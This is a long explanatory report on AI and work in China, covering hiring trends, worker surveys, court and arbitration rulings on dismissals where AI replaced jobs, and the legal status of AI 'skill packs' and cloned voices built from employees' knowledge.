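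Language and image models were already good at the work of the three declining occupations in 2025. The growth in AI jobs is harder to judge, because the percentages don't show how many such jobs there are and other figures conflict with them. Reuters reported that AI-related job advertisements rose by 74% in 2025. Zhaopin's own figures for the first three quarters of that year, in China Daily, show a rise of only 3%, while the number of applicants rose by 39%. The sources presumably define an AI job differently. If Zhaopin's figures for 2025 are representative, people who retrained for AI work would have faced much more competition for each job.

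### What workers fear

The largest recent survey of Chinese workers' attitudes comes from Tencent, the internet company, and Fudan University in Shanghai. Their report covers 6,691 people who took part in both rounds. Zhuang reports that 54.3% felt uneasy that AI could do the core tasks of their job, and 62.0% worried that people who were better at using AI would replace them. Xia's experience resembles the second fear, except that her replacements were less skilled than she was.

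In the survey, the respondents most skilled with AI were the most anxious. They scored 71.3 on an index of personal anxiety, against 60.5 for beginners. They were also more confident that they could adapt, scoring 84.8 against beginners' 64.5. Zhuang's explanation is that frequent users can see how much of their own work the tools can do. These results make it doubtful that public education about AI would calm people down.

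Many respondents saw benefits in using AI. Among those who used it at work, 79.0% said it left them more time for judgement or creative tasks, and 74.2% of all respondents thought that learning to use it would make them more competitive. Tencent sells AI products, which is a reason for some caution about how its researchers framed the questions. Citi's smaller survey also found mixed views. Most people expected AI to replace many jobs in general but were divided about their own, and younger respondents felt the least secure.

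These surveys measure expectations, and workers can be too optimistic or too pessimistic about their own prospects. Their fears affect the economy even when they are mistaken. Chan and Fu reported that Chinese consumers were reluctant to spend partly because they worried about losing their jobs.

### Is AI to blame, or the weak economy?

China's labour market was in trouble before companies could have replaced many people with AI. The property market, once the main source of domestic growth, began to shrink about five years ago. Youth unemployment passed 20% in 2023, under the old definition that included students. ChatGPT was then only months old, and few Chinese companies had changed how they worked because of it. AI therefore cannot have originally caused high youth unemployment, though it may be making it worse. Xing of ANZ blamed both weak domestic demand and the adoption of AI.

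The best attempt to separate the two is a study of nearly 10 million online job advertisements that Bloomberg described in November. Hiring for jobs exposed to AI fell by about 10 percentage points more than hiring for less exposed jobs, according to Prime. A general slump should reduce hiring in both groups, so a larger fall in exposed jobs means that something is hurting them in particular, and AI is an obvious candidate. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mainland China, where advertisements grew faster in the less exposed occupations.

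The gap may have other causes. Real estate and private education have both been in recession, and both employ many people who write, sell, design or do paperwork, which are highly exposed kinds of work. Unless the researchers compared jobs within the same industry, some of the 10 points may be due to those recessions. Online advertisements also leave out much of the labour market. PwC counted around 4.6 million advertisements in the most exposed quarter of occupations in 2025, far more than in the other groups, and warned that this reflects a limitation of the mainland data. The study also measures hiring rather than job losses, so it cannot show how many of the 70 million jobs in Citi's figure have already been lost.

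The two causes are often impossible to separate in individual layoffs. Many of the workers in the Global Neighbours article said that falling revenue and the slow economy were still the main pressures on their employers, and that AI let struggling companies maintain output with fewer people. Fei's boss may have been asking about coding because the company needed to save money anyway.

AI may also be weakening demand further. James Farquharson reports in *China's AI Jobs Problem* (2026) that Chinese economists fear it could deepen the country's economic imbalances. If companies produce more with fewer staff while households earn and spend less, unsold goods will put further pressure on companies to cut costs. Eswar Prasad, an economist at Cornell University, told Chan and Fu that AI would probably raise productivity across the board but could severely disrupt employment.

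Two trends could offset some of the job losses. China's population is ageing and shrinking, and Xuenan Cao of San Francisco Bay University told the same reporters that automation could partly make up for the missing workers. Bloomberg's economists expected high-tech and green industries to create tens of millions of jobs by 2030, although many of the people losing work elsewhere would lack the skills for them. Neither trend does much to help graduates looking for a first job in 2026. The evidence that AI is reducing hiring is strongest for editing, customer service and design. Across the labour market as a whole, the property slump and weak spending remain the better-supported explanation for weak hiring.

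## Can a Chinese employer dismiss someone because AI now does the job?

Chinese law allows an employer to lay people off because of new technology, but the procedure is meant for groups of workers, and few companies have used it for AI. Employers have more often tried to dismiss people one at a time under the clause on "a major change in objective circumstances", the practice Zhang criticised in the June editorial. Courts and labour authorities have published four such disputes since December 2025, from Beijing, Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Yantai, and the employer lost each one.

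### The grounds for dismissal

The National People's Congress' *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007, amended 2012) allows an employer to dismiss a worker who does not agree to leave only on the grounds it lists. The employer also needs the worker's written agreement to change the job or the pay (Article 35), so it cannot unilaterally demote a worker when AI takes over part of the work.

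To use Article 40(3), an employer must show that the objective circumstances behind the contract have changed so much that the two sides can no longer carry it out. It must also have negotiated with the worker over changes to the contract, such as a move to another post, and failed to reach agreement. It may then dismiss the worker with 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay. The statute does not define "objective circumstances", so arbitrators and judges have to decide whether adopting AI counts as such a change.

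Article 41 covers economic layoffs, in which a company needs to cut at least 20 people, or at least 10% of its staff if that is fewer. For a company with 50 employees, the threshold is five. The permitted reasons include bankruptcy reorganisation, serious business difficulties and "major technological innovation". A company that gives new technology as its reason must first try changing people's contracts, and may lay off only those it still does not need.

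The company must explain the situation to the union or the whole staff 30 days in advance, listen to their opinions and report its plan to the labour authorities, though the article doesn't require official approval. When choosing whom to keep, the company must favour people on long or open-ended contracts and the only earners in families with children or elderly dependants. If it hires again within six months, it must tell the people it laid off and give them priority over equally suitable applicants.

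Article 42 protects some workers from both kinds of dismissal, including women who are pregnant, on maternity leave or nursing, people on sick leave within the permitted period, and anyone with 15 years' continuous service who is less than five years from retirement. The employer must also give the union its reasons before any one-sided dismissal (Article 43). If the dismissal breaks the law, the union can demand a correction, and the employer must consider the objection and reply in writing, but the union cannot veto the dismissal.

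An employer might also try to use Article 40(2), which covers workers who cannot do their job, to dismiss someone who struggles with new AI tools. The employer would first have to train or transfer the person, then show that he or she still cannot do the work.

### What a dismissed worker can claim

A worker lawfully dismissed under Article 40 or 41 receives severance of one month's wages for each year of service. A remaining period of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one adds half a month's wages. The monthly wage is the worker's average over the 12 months before the dismissal (Article 47).

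If the dismissal was unlawful, the worker can insist on keeping the job (Article 48). A worker who does not want it back, or whose contract can no longer continue, receives twice the severance instead (Article 87). For someone who earned 25,000 yuan a month and had worked at the company for exactly four years, the amounts would be:

| Outcome | Calculation | Payment (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful dismissal with 30 days' notice | 4 × 25,000 | 100,000 |
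| Lawful dismissal with a month's pay instead of notice | 100,000 + 25,000 | 125,000 |
| Unlawful dismissal | 2 × 100,000 | 200,000 |

The statute caps severance only for workers who earn more than three times the local average wage. For them, the calculation uses three times the average instead of their actual wage and counts no more than 12 years of service. If the local average were 8,000 yuan a month, the worker in the example would get severance of 96,000 yuan, or 192,000 for unlawful dismissal.

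Double compensation is a fairly weak deterrent. In the example, a company that breaks the law pays at most 100,000 yuan more than if it had obeyed, and only if the worker brings a claim and wins. That amount equals four months of the wages it no longer pays. Reinstatement would be worse for the company, but all four workers in the published cases asked for money.

### The Beijing award

Liu had collected map data by hand for a technology company in Beijing since July 2009. In early 2024 the company switched entirely to AI-automated collection and abolished his department. It dismissed him at the end of that year under Article 40(3). The city's human resources bureau published the dispute on 26 December 2025 in its annual set of typical arbitration cases, as Beijing Daily reported.

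The published decision was therefore an arbitration award, although the Bloomberg story *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) attributed it to a court. According to the international law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the employer challenged the award and lost in two courts. Beijing Daily's account mentions only the arbitration, so the law firm is the only source for the judgments. If the employer did lose in court, the decision carries considerably more weight.

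The arbitrators relied on guidance that Beijing's high court and arbitration commission had issued in April 2024. It defines a major change as one that the two sides could not have foreseen when they signed the contract, and that makes the main terms impossible to carry out or makes the cost of carrying them out plainly unfair. Typical examples are natural disasters and changes in law or policy that force a company to move or stop production. The arbitrators held that adopting AI was different because the company had chosen it to compete, and that by dismissing Liu, the company had passed the normal risk of technological change on to him.

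The facts favored the employer more in this case than in the other three, since the manual work had stopped and the whole department had closed. But the company also failed to prove that it had negotiated with Liu over another job, so it would probably have lost even if the arbitrators had accepted AI as a major change.

### The Hangzhou judgment

Zhou joined a technology company in Hangzhou in November 2022 as a quality supervisor on 25,000 yuan a month. He checked the answers of large language models and filtered out illegal material and breaches of privacy. Once the models could do the checking themselves, the company offered him a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan, 40% less. Zhou refused and the company dismissed him. He won at arbitration. The company challenged the decision in a district court in August 2025, then appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, and lost both times,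 according to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

Reports differ on how open the company was about its reasons. China Youth Daily reported that the company dismissed Zhou in January 2025, citing the "impact of AI technology". According to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*, Zhou learned only during the arbitration that the company thought AI could do his work.

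The intermediate court published the case on 28 April 2026. It held that a major change usually means something like a relocation or a merger, and that the company had not shown that the contract was impossible to carry out. It also held that the job the company offered was not a reasonable alternative because the pay cut was so large. Shi Guoqiang, the presiding judge, found that the company had dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper.

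The published facts don't easily explain why Zhou received more than 260,000 yuan. Someone who joined in November 2022 and left in January 2025 would be owed two and a half months' severance, so double compensation at 25,000 yuan a month would be 125,000 yuan. The most likely explanation is that the award was added to the 311,695 yuan that the company offered when it dismissed him. If that offer consisted of 286,695 yuan in severance and a month's notice pay, doubling the severance and subtracting the offer leaves 261,695 yuan. This would fit eHangzhou's statement that Zhou won "additional compensation". But severance of that size would require more than 11 years of recognised service, perhaps including earlier work for a related company, and none of the reports mentions any.

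### The Guangzhou judgment

Wei had been a graphic designer at a technology company in Guangzhou for just over three years when it reorganised. The company abolished his post, arguing that AI could do the work, and created posts for designers who handle whole projects. It discussed only severance with Wei. When they could not agree, it dismissed him under Article 40(3) and paid about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 in place of notice (Southern Metropolis Daily, June 2026).

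The arbitrators rejected Wei's claim and found that the dismissal was lawful, as Li Guijie of China Youth Daily reported in July. Wei then sued, and the Nansha District People's Court awarded him a further 35,000 yuan or so, the difference between severance and double compensation. The Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment.

The company claimed that it had orally offered Wei one of the new design jobs, but it had no evidence of this, and Wei said he would have accepted the job. The judges pointed out that such an offer would show that the company still needed designers, which helped Wei's case.

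Chen Shiyuan, the appeal judge in the case, said that the question of whether AI replacement is a major change "cannot be answered wholesale" (不能一概而论). In Chen's view, a court should ask whether AI's takeover of a particular job in its industry has become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. It should also ask whether the job's function has disappeared for good, and whether training or a transfer could have kept the contract going (Workers' Daily, 25 June 2026).

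Sixth Tone also mentions a 2024 Guangzhou ruling in favour of a designer whose employer had replaced the job with programs including the image generator Midjourney. This may be an earlier stage of the same dispute or a separate case.

### The Yantai judgment

The intermediate court in Yantai, Shandong province, published the latest of the four cases in November 2026. The employee, Kang, had been a company cashier since August 2015 and had an open-ended contract. In September 2024 the company said it would abolish the post because its finance system was becoming "intelligent", and that Kang was not suitable for any of its vacancies. It had not tried Kang in another job or provided training.

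The company lost at arbitration and again in court, and had to pay another 78,000 yuan. According to Shuimu, a Yantai news site, the judges found that the company's documents proved only how it had made the decision, not that the new technology had made it necessary to abolish the post. Others in the finance department were still working. The company had also judged Kang unsuitable before the talks began and said during them that it would not pursue a transfer, so the judges concluded that it had been negotiating Kang's departure rather than a new job.

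The company's union had objected in writing that the company had skipped the required negotiation, and the court cited the objection in its reasoning. The union's right under Article 43 is limited, but in this case it gave the worker useful evidence.

### How common are these disputes?

Four published cases are weak evidence of how often employers win. Courts and labour bureaus choose which disputes to publicise as models, so an employer that dismissed someone lawfully is unlikely to appear among them. Wei lost at arbitration, so decision-makers have disagreed even about a case that the courts later found straightforward.

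Labour disputes in Hangzhou rose 61.68% in 2025 to 12,359, according to Sixth Tone. The city's intermediate court noted a marked increase in disputes involving AI and other new technology, but the weak economy probably also contributed to the overall rise, and the Supreme People's Court's 2025 interpretation on social insurance may have too.

Wu Bowen, the Beijing judge, told Workers' Daily that the AI disputes came from programming, graphic and animation design, data entry, telephone customer service, assembly and materials handling, and basic translation. Some are about pay cuts, heavier workloads or personal data rather than replacement, and one in Suzhou followed a dismissal that an automated points system had triggered.

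### Has China banned AI layoffs?

Many reports gave the impression that Chinese employers cannot dismiss someone because AI now does the job. Swezey's headline reported a ruling that companies "can't lay off workers on AI grounds". After the Beijing award, Zhang Yushuo wrote in *Beijing Labor Arbitration Case Declares AI-Driven Layoffs to Be Illegal* (Yicai, 2025) that dismissing employees because AI had replaced their roles was unlawful under Chinese labour law. Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) described the rulings as "a significant precedent". In July 2026 Zhonggong Wang, a union news site, said that adopting AI was not a statutory ground for layoffs.

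The union site's claim is wrong as a general statement, because Article 41 lists major technological innovation among the grounds for an economic layoff. The four employers lost under a different article, and these decisions do not bind other courts. The Supreme People's Court could settle the matter with a judicial interpretation, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have issued any guidance on AI and dismissal.

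Shen Jianfeng, the law professor whom Workers' Daily interviewed after the editorial, explained how the two articles fit together. Article 40(3) refers to "objective circumstances" and Article 41 to "objective economic circumstances". Article 41 lists changes of product, major technological innovation and changes in business methods, and then adds "other" major changes in objective economic circumstances, which implies that technological innovation is itself a change of this kind. Shen said that replacing a job with AI is in essence a major technological innovation, so it is a possible reason for an economic layoff but not for an individual dismissal under Article 40(3).

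Oddly, this reading would let a company with 1,000 employees lay off 20 translators because of AI, but not dismiss one translator for the same reason without that person's consent. There is some logic to this, because a collective layoff involves the union and the labour authorities, while an employee facing dismissal alone has much less help. But the rule also gives a company that needs to cut five jobs a reason to cut 20, so that the cuts qualify as a collective layoff.

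Chen's approach leaves employers more room to use Article 40(3). Chen also excluded the grounds for economic layoffs from "objective circumstances", which would seem to settle the question in Shen's favour, but then allowed that AI might qualify in some industries. One way to reconcile the two statements is to distinguish changes an employer chooses, such as installing AI to save on wages, from changes it does not choose, such as a translation agency losing all its customers because they have started to use AI themselves.

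The Hangzhou court took a different view again of which reasons can justify dismissal. In a statement that Swezey quotes, it said that the company's reasons did not include "business downsizing or operational difficulties", which suggests that these might have justified the dismissal. Serious business difficulties are also a ground in Article 41, so on Shen's reading they should not support a dismissal under Article 40(3) either. The courts agree that the employers in these cases acted unlawfully, but not on the rule for deciding such cases.

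The difference will matter more as AI improves. The dismissals in Beijing, Hangzhou and Yantai took place between late 2024 and early 2025, when it was still fairly easy to show that a company needed some people for the work. An employer whose AI does the whole job has a better case under Chen's test, but not under the reasoning of the Beijing arbitrators, which Zhang repeated in the editorial. On that reasoning, it does not matter how good the AI is, because the company still chose to adopt it.

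Few employers have tried Article 41. Yu Yue, the Beijing lawyer, told Workers' Daily that it could apply to AI, but that the standard for "major technological innovation" is unclear, the procedure is strict and the cost is high. A company must also announce its layoff plans to its staff and the authorities, which is unattractive to employers that prefer quiet layoffs. The October guidelines also address advance notice.

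Jiang, a 32-year-old data developer in finance, told Workers' Daily that his company would dismiss half of his department in the second half of 2026 because AI could do most of its work. If the cuts affected at least 20 people or a tenth of the company's staff, the employer could try to justify them under Article 41 as the result of technological innovation, but it would first have to offer employees changes to their contracts.

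### The employers' case and the duty to retrain

The employers' best argument is that they have little choice about adopting AI. A mapping company that keeps collecting data by hand while its competitors automate will lose business, and the Beijing arbitrators themselves described the switch as an adaptation to market competition. The government is also urging companies to adopt AI. Lu Jingbo, a Shanghai lawyer who advises the ACFTU, acknowledged the pressure on companies in an interview with CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel. But Lu argued that support for new technology does not entitle companies to cut staff at will, and that the balance between companies and workers is lost if companies take all the gains while workers bear the losses.

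Employers can also question whether AI was foreseeable. Under the Beijing guidance, that depends on what the two sides could foresee when they made the contract, and Liu started work in 2009. He and the company probably did not expect AI to collect map data 15 years later. The arbitrators reasoned that a business should expect technological change in general. That is a sensible way to divide the risk, but it interprets "foresee" so broadly that almost any new technology would count as foreseeable.

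Yin Feiyang, a doctoral researcher at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues that the present rules are poorly suited to AI. In an article that Li Guijie cites, Yin proposes that companies be required to find new work for the people they replace, and that the law encourage regular training. Hong Guibin, a Shanghai labour lawyer, told Li that the law has no gap and that courts only need to apply it to new technology. An employer should have to show that all the person's work has disappeared and that it tried to offer another post.

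The scholars in the June editorial also want employers to be required to discuss a transfer and offer retraining before AI replaces a post. The Beijing arbitrators have already advised employers to consider contract changes, training and internal transfers first, and CGTN reports that the Hangzhou ruling "encouraged" companies to retrain people for more skilled work and to pay extra commuting or relocation costs. These recommendations do not make retraining a legal requirement. Article 40(3) requires the employer to negotiate a change to the contract, but it does not mention training or specify how good the alternative job must be.

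Courts have started to fill this gap through the evidence they ask for. In Wei's case, the company could not prove that the contract had become impossible to carry out, partly because it had not offered training. Jiang Xiaotong, Zhou's lawyer, told Sixth Tone that she expects courts to examine whether an employer has met its duties to train and reassign staff. Her prediction is partly a hope, since she represented the winning side, but the later Guangzhou and Yantai cases support it.

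A judicial interpretation could turn the recommendation into a fixed condition for dismissal. It would need to specify how much training is enough, how large a pay cut a worker must accept and what happens when the company has no suitable vacancy. It could even help employers, if it made retraining and a fair transfer offer sufficient for a lawful dismissal. At present a company that does both may still lose, because a court can hold that adopting AI is never a major change. The editorial does not address the possibility that a new rule could help employers.

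### What the rulings do not reach

The rulings protect people whom an employer dismisses against their will. A job can end in several other ways when AI takes over the work, and the Labour Contract Law treats them differently:

| How the job ends | What the employer needs | Is severance due? |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides agree (Article 36) | The worker's consent | Yes, if the employer proposed it |
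| A fixed-term contract expires (Article 44) | No reason beyond the expiry | Yes, unless the worker refuses renewal on the same or better terms |
| The worker resigns (Articles 37 and 38) | Nothing | No, unless the employer broke certain duties, such as paying wages in full |
| Either side ends hourly part-time work (Article 71) | Nothing | No |

Negotiated exits are probably the most important of these. Yu said that since early 2025 companies have been telling employees that AI has reduced the need for staff and trying to agree on terms for their departure. These cases become disputes only if the talks fail. Taylor Wessing, which advises employers, recommends agreement as one of the lawful alternatives to Article 40(3). The worker in the example above might accept 150,000 yuan at once rather than pursue 200,000 through arbitration and two courts. Zhou's dispute lasted more than a year. The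 rulings still help workers who settle, because they can point to double compensation when they bargain.

Employers can also wait for contracts to run out, although a worker who renews after two consecutive fixed terms, or who has ten years' service, can generally insist on an open-ended contract (Article 14). A recent recruit on a first contract has much less security, and the employer can let the contract expire without mentioning AI.

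Some workers resign because there is less work. Liang, a denture technician at a dental clinic, told Workers' Daily that digital equipment had reduced her workload and her bonus, and that two technicians could now do what used to take five. Some of her colleagues were preparing to resign. If they do, the clinic will have reduced its staff without dismissing anyone, and will normally owe them nothing.

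The Labour Contract Law does not help people whom a company never hires. A graduate who cannot find a junior design job has no contract to enforce, even if AI is the only reason the job no longer exists. Strong protection against dismissal could make this somewhat worse, because it gives companies a reason to hire fewer people.

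## Who owns what a worker knows once it has been used to train an AI?

No Chinese statute directly addresses this question. A company that copies what an employee knows has to consider separate rules on personal data, copyright, trade secrets and the person's voice or likeness. None of them clearly covers the most valuable part of the copy, the person's judgement about how to do the job. The rules on dismissal don't help either, because a company can make the copy while the person still works there, or after a voluntary resignation.

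### How a skill pack is made

The best-documented tool is colleague.skill. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built it in under four hours and released it on the software-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2026. According to Jiang's *Colleague Skill*, Zhou meant it for teams whose colleague had quit and left "a mountain of unmaintained docs". Caixin Global's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) reported that it earned nearly 15,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes, within days.

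*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program works. The user gives it an alias for the person, a short profile if there is one, and source material: messages from workplace apps such as Feishu, DingTalk and Slack, exported WeChat chats, email archives, PDFs or screenshots. The program then uses a language model to produce two files from this material. The first, work.md, holds the person's procedures, standards and rules of thumb. The second, persona.md, describes how the person writes and deals with people. The program combines them in a third file, SKILL.md, which an AI agent opens when a task calls for it. An agent can also use the work file alone.

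A pack modelled on an experienced programmer might have the agent check new code for login controls, input validation and exposure of sensitive data before minor issues. If the copy gets the person wrong, the user can type "he would not say that". The program records the situation, the wrong answer and the right one, then saves the old version of the pack and writes a new version.

Strictly speaking, none of this trains an AI. The underlying model stays the same and reads the file much as a new recruit would read a manual. The distinction matters legally because anyone with access can read, correct or delete a text file, while it is much harder to remove one employee's emails from a model trained on them.

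Zhou and colleagues do not claim that a skill pack reproduces a person or improves anyone's work. They leave open whether a pack made from a good code reviewer would find the same faults the reviewer would. *mimeo* (2026), which presents a similar program, notes that the published description of colleague.skill does not mention checking each quotation against its source. A pack could therefore attribute to a former employee something they never wrote.

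Gao Yuan, a programmer in Chengdu, told China Youth Daily (June 2026) that skill packs capture only the parts of experience that people can repeat and describe. Xiao Bo, a product manager interviewed in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026), compared the rest to a master craftsman's sense of touch. These are developers' opinions, not test results. A stronger model will do more with the same skill pack, but it cannot recover a judgement that nobody recorded.

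An employer may not need a faithful copy of a worker, since a good checklist is enough for much office work. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026), a study of skill files in general, found step-by-step instructions in 49.2% of them and an assigned persona in only 1.3%.

### The cases in Shandong and Beijing

China's best-known digital avatar is a copy of a human-resources specialist who apparently agreed to it. After he resigned from a games-media company in Shandong province, the company trained the avatar on his working habits and conversations. It answered routine questions, sent interview invitations and made slides and spreadsheets. The Jerusalem Post, citing the state-owned Securities Times, reported that a current employee called the avatar a bold internal test and found it "a bit clumsy". Hou's source at the company also said the man had consented, but both accounts come from the company's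 side.

The Beijing case is closer to what Zhang complained about in the June editorial. Hu Yuxuan, who works in operations at an internet company, told Workers' Daily that in early 2026 his employer ordered everyone in its core departments to "raise crayfish", slang for running AI agents. Staff had to keep feeding the agents traces of their work and their experience so the agents would learn to imitate them. This is one employee's account, but the people he says were given the order still depended on the company for their wages.

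Some employers prefer to pool what a whole team knows. *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working*, by Luo, Tang and Han, cites an engineer at a Seattle cloud company who told them that the engineer's team had put its shared security checks into skills that review new code. A pooled copy is less unsettling for each worker, but it is also harder for any one of them to claim a right in it.

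### When does an employer need consent?

The Personal Information Protection Law covers information about identifiable people, which includes most work chats and emails. When an employer relies on consent, the employee must give it voluntarily, explicitly and with full knowledge of what the data is for. A new purpose requires new consent (Article 14), and the employee can withdraw consent (Article 15). Zhang wanted these consent rules and the minimum-necessity principle in Article 6 applied strictly.

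But consent is only one of several legal bases in Article 13. An employer does not need it for data that is necessary to conclude or perform a contract with the person, or to manage human resources under lawfully adopted company rules or a collective contract. The exception is sensible, since a company could hardly run its payroll if employees could refuse to give a bank account number. It also weakens Zhang's remedy considerably. If making digital avatars counts as necessary human resources management, the employer can make them without asking, however strictly the consent rule is enforced.

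Luo and colleagues overstate the law when they write that all processing of employee data must be necessary for human resources management, because an employer can rely on consent instead. They also report intense debate over whether making an AI avatar of a former employee would meet the necessity test. The case against is stronger, because a company no longer manages someone who has left, and companies managed their staff without avatars until very recently.

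At least one manager makes a similar distinction. For *驭数明规，法护劳权* (2026), Wuhan University law students interviewed workers, managers and officials in several provinces between July and early September. The human resources director of an internet technology company in Anqing said employers should distinguish data they need for contracts and ordinary personnel management from data put to "innovative" uses such as digital avatars.

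For current staff the question is more open. An employer could include making skill packs in its company rules and call it training or knowledge management. It would have to discuss such rules with the staff and the union under Article 4 of the Labour Contract Law. This gives employees some protection as a group, but no individual right to refuse.

The minimum-necessity principle applies even where consent is unnecessary, but how much data it allows depends heavily on how the company describes its purpose. An avatar that answers routine questions about interviews needs templates and policies, not private conversations. If the purpose is to imitate a person's judgement, almost any message could be relevant. A personnel specialist's messages are also likely to contain data about job applicants and colleagues, and the specialist cannot consent for them.

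Luo and colleagues also cite China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require lawful sources for training data and the consent of the people concerned. Those rules apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover an avatar that only a company's staff use.

An employee who withdraws consent can ask the company to delete the data. If the data is in a skill pack, the company can delete the file or make a new one without that person's records. If the data was used to train a model and the company cannot technically delete it, Article 47 lets the company keep it in storage, as long as it stops all other processing. An architect at a technology company in Chengdu told the students that developers can provide for deletion from the start, and that it often depends on whether the company wants them to.

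### What an employee's signature is worth

The students' interviews support the doubts of Cheng Huibing, the Beijing judge, about employees' consent. A technician in Guiyang said that the company explained why it collected voice and facial data and asked staff to sign an authorisation. The technician treated it as a standard form and signed without reading it closely. A worker in Guangzhou with years of experience believed that employees should be able to refuse to let their data train an avatar, but worried that seeming uncooperative could mean missing out on awards and good evaluations.

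A former employee of an online education company, interviewed in Xiaogan, described more direct pressure. The company collected chat records, emails, course plans and recordings of training sessions without fully explaining how it would use them or how long it would keep them. It also asked staff to hand in sample lessons and sales scripts, and linked these "knowledge contributions" to performance reviews. Zhang wanted to forbid this practice. A ban would have helped this employee but would do less for the worker in Guangzhou, who was afraid of what a manager would think, not of a written rule.

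These individual interviews cannot show how common such pressure is. Some employers were more careful. A manufacturer in Dongguan said it offered an alternative to employees who refused to clock in by face scan. The lawyers at the Anqing company had blocked a plan to use employees' file downloads and the frequency of their messages to predict who would resign, partly because employees would not have known about it. Companies willing to discuss privacy with law students are probably more careful than most.

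Employees who cannot refuse openly may hold back what they know. Soon after colleague.skill spread, Deng Xiaoxian, a product manager with a law degree, released a tool called anti-distillation.skill. It removes the useful part of a document but keeps the text looking professional. Hou's newspaper, China Daily, tested it on the advice to open a feature article with a character in a specific, action-filled scene. The tool changed this to say that an opening "can take different forms".

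Full-time workers in the United States behaved the same way in a large online survey experiment. Cullen and Li (2025) found that they shared less of their expertise once they knew that their employer could use it to train AI. An employer that forces its staff to consent may therefore get worse training material than one that pays for it.

### Who owns the file?

Copyright protects the wording of a skill pack and any code in it, but not the working method it describes. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons, in *企业AI Skill法律实务* (2026), explains that ownership depends on how the pack came about and on whether it resembles a text or a computer program:

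| How the skill pack came about | Who normally holds the copyright |
|---|---|
| The company sets the goal and standards, organises the team and takes responsibility for the result | The company |
| An employee writes guidance and examples as part of the job | The employee, but the company has priority in using it within its business |
| An employee whose job includes building such tools writes a pack that works like software | Usually the company |
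| An employee makes it on his or her own initiative, outside the duties of the job | Usually the employee |

The second row would probably surprise many employers. A company does not normally get the copyright in an employee's written guidance by paying the salary and providing the computer and the AI account. Under the Copyright Law, however, the employee needs the company's agreement to let anyone else use the work in the same way during the two years after finishing it. A company that wants to sell the pack to clients needs a contract that allows it. It may also need permission to keep revising a text after the employee leaves, whereas the lawful owner of a copy of a program may make necessary changes to it.

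Trade secret law protects the company more strongly. It covers secret, commercially valuable information that the company has taken reasonable steps to keep confidential, such as unpublished prices or detailed customer records. A skill pack often contains both trade secrets and the employee's own wording. The employee may then own the text but be unable to publish it because of the secrets in it, and the company cannot sell the text even though it owns those secrets.

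This analysis assumes that an employee wrote the pack. With colleague.skill, the software writes the pack from the employee's messages and documents. The employee may have some copyright in those sources, but it offers little protection against a file that copies their method but not their wording.

### Who owns the know-how?

Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become ‘skills’*, argue that neither data protection law nor intellectual property law covers tacit knowledge, the kind people use but can't put into words. Data protection law governs information about a person, and copyright covers works that somebody has written. An experienced buyer's sense of when a supplier is bluffing is neither information about the buyer nor a written work.

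Several Chinese scholars think that such knowledge should belong to the worker. Fan Wei, a labour economist at Capital University of Economics and Business, told China Youth Daily that companies should not take it by force. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University agrees with the principle, according to The World of Chinese (2026), and wants employment contracts to define who may use the knowledge. That would give employees certainty, but the terms might not favour them, because employers usually draft the contracts. Luo and colleagues quote the lawyer Yu Zehui as saying that a clause giving the company all "work products" does not automatically let it indefinitely use personal data or personality traits for AI training.

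In a recent Beijing case on a related question, a consulting company sued a former project manager for more than 200,000 yuan, claiming that the manager had withheld customer information and deleted files. The Beijing No. 3 Intermediate People's Court rejected every claim. It held that departing employees must cooperate with a reasonable handover, but only of things that they actually controlled and that related directly to their jobs. Li Kun, a judge at the court, told China Youth Daily (November 2026) that the industry knowledge and negotiating experience people gain at work are not the employer's resources.

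That supports the scholars only up to a point, because Li Kun was talking about what an employee may take to the next job. The employee's freedom to use experience elsewhere does not stop the old employer from keeping a copy of it. When scholars write that know-how "belongs" to workers, they usually want workers to be able to prevent the copying or charge for it. No Chinese court appears to have recognised such a right.

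### The cloned voice in Hangzhou

A copy of someone's voice is easier to challenge. In June 2026 the Binjiang District People's Court in Hangzhou announced a judgment in favour of a performer who had worked for a culture company as a "virtual artist", livestreaming and making videos. The performer's contract, signed in April 2022, gave the company the intellectual property in the work. In August 2023 the company asked for recordings for a voice and AI training project, saying it urgently needed them for internal tests. The performer asked about a contract and a licence fee but got no clear answer.

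The performer left in September 2024 and soon found that the company had used the recordings to make an AI voice for one of its characters. According to Hangzhou's Daily Business News (2026), the voice appeared in livestreams, shopping-centre displays and a product on the games platform Steam. The company argued that it owned the copyright in the recordings and could use them as it liked.

The court relied on Article 1023 of the Civil Code, which protects a person's voice much as it protects their image. West China Metropolis Daily (2026) reports that the test was whether people could still recognise the individual after the AI processing. They could, because the tone and pronunciation were so similar. The court held that an agreement on intellectual property does not transfer personality rights, so owning the recordings did not entitle the company to clone the voice. It also noted that the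 company had discussed authorisation with the performer and therefore knew it needed separate permission and would have to pay. It ordered the company to stop, apologise in writing and pay 20,000 yuan of the 100,000 claimed. Neither side appealed.

The ruling gives other employees a useful argument against broad clauses on work products, but the recognition test would be hard for most office workers to meet. Wang Tianyu, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences researcher whose ideas on sharing income Workers' Daily had reported, told Luo and colleagues that the Civil Code could also protect a linguistic style if the public could recognise the person from it. Few accountants have such a style. A company could also discard the persona file and keep the work file, retaining most of the economic value with little risk of a personality rights claim.

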